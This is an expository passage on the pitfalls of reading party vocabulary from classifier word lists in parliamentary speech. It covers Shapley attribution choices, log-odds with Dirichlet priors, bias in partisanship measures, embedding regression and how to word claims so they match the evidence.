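A word list can describe a classifier accurately and still describe a party poorly, because the classifier is trained only to tell parties apart. Suppose two parties each devote a fifth of their speeches to health care and discuss it in the same words. Those words don't help separate the parties, so they will be missing from both lists, and a reader could wrongly conclude that neither party cares about health.

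The classifier also doesn't need every word on which the parties differ. Suppose Social Democrats say "solidarity", "welfare" and "equality" more often than Moderates do, usually in the same speeches. One classifier might rely on "solidarity" and another on "welfare", and both could be equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this problem the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Retraining reveals some of the alternatives, but a training procedure that favours certain kinds of words may find the same ones every time. A word's absence from a stable list is therefore weak evidence that the party doesn't use it.

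### True to the model or true to the data

Whether an explanation should give credit to "welfare" when the classifier uses only "solidarity" depends on its purpose. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, examine this choice for Shapley values, where it comes down to how one defines v(S), the output for a text with missing words. There are two common versions:

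interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x) | do(S) ]

observational: v(S) = E[ f(x) | S ]

The observational version is SHAP's own definition, and the interventional one is the shortcut that fills the gaps regardless of the remaining words.

Suppose that a linear classifier gives "labour" a weight of 1 and ignores "market". The counts of the two words have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, and in one speech both are one above average. The interventional scores are 1 for "labour" and 0 for "market". In the observational version, knowing the count of "market" raises the expected count of "labour" by 0.8. "Market" therefore adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.4, even though the classifier never uses it. "Labour" gets the remaining 0.6.

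Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not in the model, but it received observational credit because it is correlated with features that were.

They argue that neither version is better in general. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, so the explanation should be true to the model. In a test on loan data, they replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values. The predicted risk of default fell much more with the interventional ranking.

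A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares more about the genes than about any particular model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a Lasso model, a linear model that penalizes absolute weights and so tends to pick a few features from each correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one.

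They got a similar improvement by changing the model instead. Unlike the Lasso, an Elastic Net also penalises the squares of the weights, so it spreads weight across correlated features. Its interventional scores recovered more of the genes than the Lasso's did. Training it took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours.

A political scientist who wants to learn about a party has a goal closer to the biologist's than to the loan applicant's. But the observational calculation assumed normally distributed features, and word counts, which are mostly zero, fit that assumption poorly, so an Elastic Net is more practical for speeches. The gene experiment also had no confounds, because the researchers created the response themselves. In parliament, spreading credit across correlated words can just as easily give more of it to the vocabulary of governing. *Statistical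 and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice of calculation a source of controversy.

### Typical compared with whom?

Suppose that in every 10,000 words, party A says "welfare" 12 times and "budget" 10 times. Party B says "welfare" 4 times and "budget" 10 times, while party C says "welfare" 12 times and "budget" 3 times. Only "welfare" distinguishes party A from party B, and only "budget" distinguishes it from party C, although party A's speeches are the same in both comparisons.

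*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compares the words Democrats and Republicans used in US Senate speeches on abortion in 1999 and 2000. Democrats favoured "woman", "women" and "right", while Republicans favoured "baby", "child" and "mother". Among Democrats, the clearest difference between female and male senators was whether they spoke of a "woman" or a "mother". The contrast between these two words looks like a difference between the parties, but it also exists within the Democratic party.

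They also compared each state's senators with the whole Senate on public land and water. The distinctive concerns included invasive species for Michigan and hunting for Alabama. A list for either party would mix such regional interests with party differences.

In a parliament with eight parties, making a separate list for each pair of parties is more informative than comparing one party with all the others combined, because the parties that speak most dominate the combined group. A word that distinguishes the Social Democrats from each of the seven other parties is much better evidence of a party vocabulary than one that distinguishes them only from the Moderates.

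### Comparing the speeches directly

Monroe and colleagues object to using classifiers for this purpose at all. A classifier estimates the probability of a party given the words, but a member of parliament's party is already known. Political scientists want to explain the choice of words given the party. Monroe and colleagues therefore recommend comparing word frequencies directly.

The simplest comparisons have the same weaknesses as the simplest ways of combining word scores. Subtracting one party's word frequencies from the other's favors common words. In the abortion debates, it put "to" at the top of the Democratic list and "the" at the top of the Republican one. Removing stop words would not have fixed this, because it would have deleted "her", which matters in a debate about abortion, and kept "Senate", which is merely common. Ratios favor rare words instead. The odds of saying "baby"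 were 5.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, but the odds of saying "April" were 7.4 times as high.

Their solution starts with the log-odds ratio and divides it by its standard error, so that a difference based on little evidence counts for less. A *Dirichlet prior* adds an imaginary count αⱼ to the real count of each word j:

δⱼ = log[ (yⱼᴬ + αⱼ) / (nᴬ + α₀ − yⱼᴬ − αⱼ) ] − log[ (yⱼᴮ + αⱼ) / (nᴮ + α₀ − yⱼᴮ − αⱼ) ]

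σⱼ² ≈ 1/(yⱼᴬ + αⱼ) + 1/(yⱼᴮ + αⱼ)

zⱼ = δⱼ / σⱼ

Here yⱼᴬ is the number of times party A uses the word, nᴬ is the total number of words in its speeches, and α₀ is the sum of all the imaginary counts. Suppose the two parties' collections are the same size and αⱼ is 1 for every word. If party A uses a word 60 times and party B 30 times, δ is log(61/31), or 0.68, and σ is 0.22, so z is about 3.1. If party A uses a word three times and party B never does, δ is larger, at log(4/1) = 1.39, but σ is 1.12, so z is only about 1.2.

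With equal imaginary counts, very common words can still rank too high. Monroe and colleagues therefore made the counts proportional to each word's frequency in Senate speeches on all topics. The following invented example shows the effect for a debate on housing. Each party's speeches contain a million words, and the second prior is equivalent to another million words of general parliamentary speech:

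| Word | Party A | Party B | z, prior of 1 per word | Uses in the general speech | z, prior from general speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 60,000 | 59,000 | 3.1 | 60,000 | 2.2 |
| "eviction" | 60 | 30 | 3.1 | 5 | 3.0 |
| A village name | 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The prior pulls "the" down because the word is common in every debate, but it barely affects "eviction", which is common only in this debate. In the real data, it removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the Republicans' top 20, and words such as "infant" and "brutal" took their place.

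Monroe and colleagues also offer a different prior for readers who want a short list of words. It sets most party differences to exactly zero. In speeches congratulating sports teams, where one would expect no party differences, only a handful of words still showed a difference, and those differences were tiny.

The formula treats every word as an independent draw, so 60 uses by one member count as much as one use each by 60 members. A z score above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, therefore doesn't show that a word is typical of a party. Even if the draws were independent and the parties identical, about 500 of 10,000 fairly common words would pass that threshold by chance. Counts need the same limit on speeches per member and minimum number of speakers as a classifier's word list.

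Counting doesn't remove the effect of government and opposition roles either. On judicial nominations, "vote" was a Democratic word when a Democratic president wanted his nominees confirmed, and became a Republican word under his Republican successor.

### How rare phrases exaggerate party differences

Rare phrases also distort measures of how far apart two parties are overall. Suppose that two parties choose their phrases in the same way, and that each phrase occurs twice. By chance, about half the phrases will come from only one party. Someone who used these frequencies to infer the speaker's party would be certain about those phrases and undecided about the rest. Their average confidence in the right party would be 75%, although the phrases contain no information about party.

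Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, show how serious this is in speeches to the US Congress from 1873 to 2016. Their vocabulary contains 508,352 two-word phrases. They define partisanship as the average probability that a listener would assign to the speaker's true party after hearing one phrase, starting from 50%:

π = ½ Σⱼ qⱼᴿ ρⱼ + ½ Σⱼ qⱼᴰ (1 − ρⱼ)

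ρⱼ = qⱼᴿ / (qⱼᴿ + qⱼᴰ)

where qⱼᴿ and qⱼᴰ are the probabilities that a Republican and a Democrat choose phrase j.

To measure the bias, they randomly reassigned the speakers' parties and repeated the calculation. The result should have been close to 0.5, but it was far higher when they used the observed frequencies directly. The bias also varied over time with the amount of speech, so it distorted the trend as well as the level. Even excluding the rarest 99% of phrases did not remove the bias.

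In one remedy, the researchers leave out each speaker in turn, use the other speakers' words to determine which party each phrase indicates, and apply the results to the speaker they left out. Their preferred remedy is a model with a penalty that shrinks party differences towards zero. The model also accounts for each speaker's state, region, gender and chamber, and for which party has the majority. When parties were assigned at random, both remedies gave results close to 0.5.

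After this correction, a listener who heard a one-minute speech would on average assign a probability of 54% to the speaker's actual party in 1873–75, 57% in 1989–90 and 73% in 2007–09. Without the correction, partisanship appeared no higher in recent years than in the past.

This also weakens the British study that used classifier accuracy to measure polarisation. Gentzkow and colleagues point out that the study's own randomisation tests showed significant partisanship, varying over time, even in artificial data where speech did not depend on party. The same check is useful for a word list. If shuffling the party labels among members produces words with equally high scores, the real scores are not evidence of a party difference. The labels should be shuffled among members rather than speeches, because shuffling by speech treats one person's habits as many separate pieces of evidence.

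The corrected lists still need interpretation. Gentzkow and colleagues print the ten most partisan phrases on each side for eight sessions of Congress. "American people" is on the lists for four of those sessions, as a Democratic phrase in 1927–28, 1987–88 and 2007–08 and as a Republican one in 2015–16. Each time, it belonged to the party that did not hold the presidency. The phrase is evidence of how the parties spoke in those sessions, but it is a poor guide to what either party stands for.

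### Words that both parties use differently

If both parties say "immigration" equally often, its log-odds ratio is zero, even if one party talks about it in connection with families and the other with crime. *Embedding regression*, which Rodriguez, Spirling and Stewart (2023), in *Embedding Regression*, introduced, compares the words around each occurrence. It starts from word embeddings, the kind of vectors that the Swedish team used to sort its lists:

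1. For each occurrence of "immigration", average the vectors of the words within a fixed distance of it.
2. Multiply the average by a matrix A, which makes the results for common words resemble their existing vectors. This gives a separate vector vᵢ for each occurrence i.
3. Fit the regression vᵢ = β₀ + β₁ × partyᵢ + error, where party is 0 or 1. The vector β₁ is the average difference between the parties, and further terms can account for other characteristics of the speaker.
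4. Measure the length of β₁ and test whether it is larger than one would expect by chance.

The words whose vectors are closest to each party's average then suggest how the parties' uses differ. The method works with few examples, which is an advantage over training separate embeddings for each party. This matters because political terms can be rare. In some years of the 1980s, British members of parliament mentioned the "special relationship" with the United States fewer than 20 times.

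In speeches to Congress from 2009 to 2016, "immigration" was among the words that Democrats and Republicans used most differently. Rodriguez and colleagues claim to measure "meaning" only in a thin sense. Their method shows that different words surround "immigration", and someone who knows the subject has to decide what that implies. The surrounding words could also differ because one party discusses immigration mainly in budget debates, so it helps to compare speeches on the same bill.

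Saynova describes a related comparison of motions in the Swedish parliament, which used separate embeddings for the two main parties. "Solidarity" was close to "welfare" for the Social Democrats and to "security" and "stability" for the Moderates. These associations fit expectations of a left-wing and a right-wing party, but the results also depended on word frequency and the text used to train the initial embeddings. Nobody has a complete list of expected associations, so finding a few recognisable ones is limited evidence that the rest are right.

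Distances between embeddings have the same bias as Gentzkow and colleagues' phrase frequencies, because random errors make two groups look further apart. Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces*, show that the squared distance is too large, on average, by the sum of the squared standard errors. They therefore subtract it:

corrected squared distance = Σₖ (bₖ² − sₖ²)

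where bₖ is the estimated difference in the k-th number of the vector and sₖ is its standard error. In their example with two-number vectors, the estimates for "immigration" are (−0.1, 1.2) for Democrats and (0, 1) for Republicans, so the squared distance is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both differences had a standard error of 0.15, the correction would subtract 0.045 and leave only 0.005.

The bias is larger when one group is much smaller than the other, so without the correction, a small party would seem to use words more distinctively than a large one even if it didn't. More data reduces the bias, but comparisons with a small group remain more inflated than those between groups of similar size. The standard errors also need to account for several speeches by the same person. Even corrected estimates varied widely between samples, so reliable comparisons may need many speakers.

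### When a classifier is worth using

Comparing word counts directly is the better starting point for claims about the vocabulary of known parties, because it is quick and anyone can check a count. A classifier is useful for questions that counts can't easily answer.

A transformer's main advantage is that it can combine many small pieces of evidence about a single speech. Researchers can use it to find a Social Democrat's speech that resembles those of another party and then read that speech closely, as the Austrian researchers did with two speeches on childcare. They can also look for party differences that don't show up in single words by reading the speeches that a transformer classifies correctly and logistic regression does not.

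A classifier can also test whether a difference between parties holds for people whose speeches were not used to find it. If a list of party words doesn't help predict the party of new members, it probably describes the original members rather than the party. Logistic regression is enough for this test. Explaining a transformer is worth the extra work only if the transformer is clearly more accurate on new speakers or is itself the object of study.

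Classifiers and counts also work well together. Researchers can use a classifier to decide what to examine and then check it by counting, as they did with Timo Kalli's phrase in Finland.

### From classifier to belief

The Swedish classifier's list for the Social Democrats included "tax cuts". These sentences about the phrase make different claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Sentence | Evidence it needs |
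|---|---|
| "This classifier relies on 'tax cuts' to identify Social Democrats." | In unseen speeches, replacing the phrase lowers the party's probability more than replacing comparison words does. |
| "Classifiers trained in this way rely on 'tax cuts'." | The result recurs when researchers retrain the classifier on different members. |
| "In these debates, Social Democrats said 'tax cuts' more often than Moderates." | The log-odds ratio is clearly larger than with shuffled party labels, and many members use the phrase. |
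| "The two parties used 'tax cuts' in different contexts." | Embedding regression finds a difference after the correction for bias, and extracts from the speeches confirm it. |
| "Social Democrats criticised tax cuts more often than Moderates did." | Readers who don't know the speaker's party classify a random sample of passages as criticism or support. |
| "They did so whether or not they were in government." | The difference appears in both roles and in debates on comparable subjects. |
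| "The Social Democratic Party opposed tax cuts." | The party's manifestos, proposals and votes from the same years show opposition. |
| "Social Democratic members believed that tax cuts were harmful." | Members say so in confidential surveys or interviews. |

The claims about speech don't depend on the claims about classifiers. Social Democrats may say "tax cuts" more often even if a classifier doesn't use the phrase, and counting is enough to show whether they do.

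A claim about the party's position needs evidence from voting records, because speech and votes can follow different trends. In the US Congress, party differences in voting shrank from the late 19th century to the mid-20th and then grew steadily. Differences in speech stayed small until the early 1990s and then rose sharply. Votes are also only indirect evidence of belief, since members may follow their party's instructions.

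Speech is similarly imperfect evidence of belief. Gentzkow and colleagues date the rise in partisan language to the 1994 Republican campaign, when consultants tested which words would persuade voters. A Republican who said "death tax" instead of "estate tax" may have sincerely opposed the tax, but the choice of words is better evidence of campaign strategy than of conviction.

Some common sentences go beyond any word list and need rewording:

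- "The Social Democrats want tax cuts" mistakes a subject for a position. "The Social Democrats often mention tax cuts" is safe if the counts support it.
- "The Moderates do not care about health care" treats a missing word as a lack of interest. The list supports only "Words about health did not rank among the main cues this classifier used to identify Moderates".
- "These are typical Social Democratic words" leaves out the comparison. "These words distinguish Social Democrats from Moderates in debates from 1993 to 2018" includes it.
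- "The typical member talks about farms and rents" commits the ecological fallacy. "Some members talk about farms and others about rents" avoids it.
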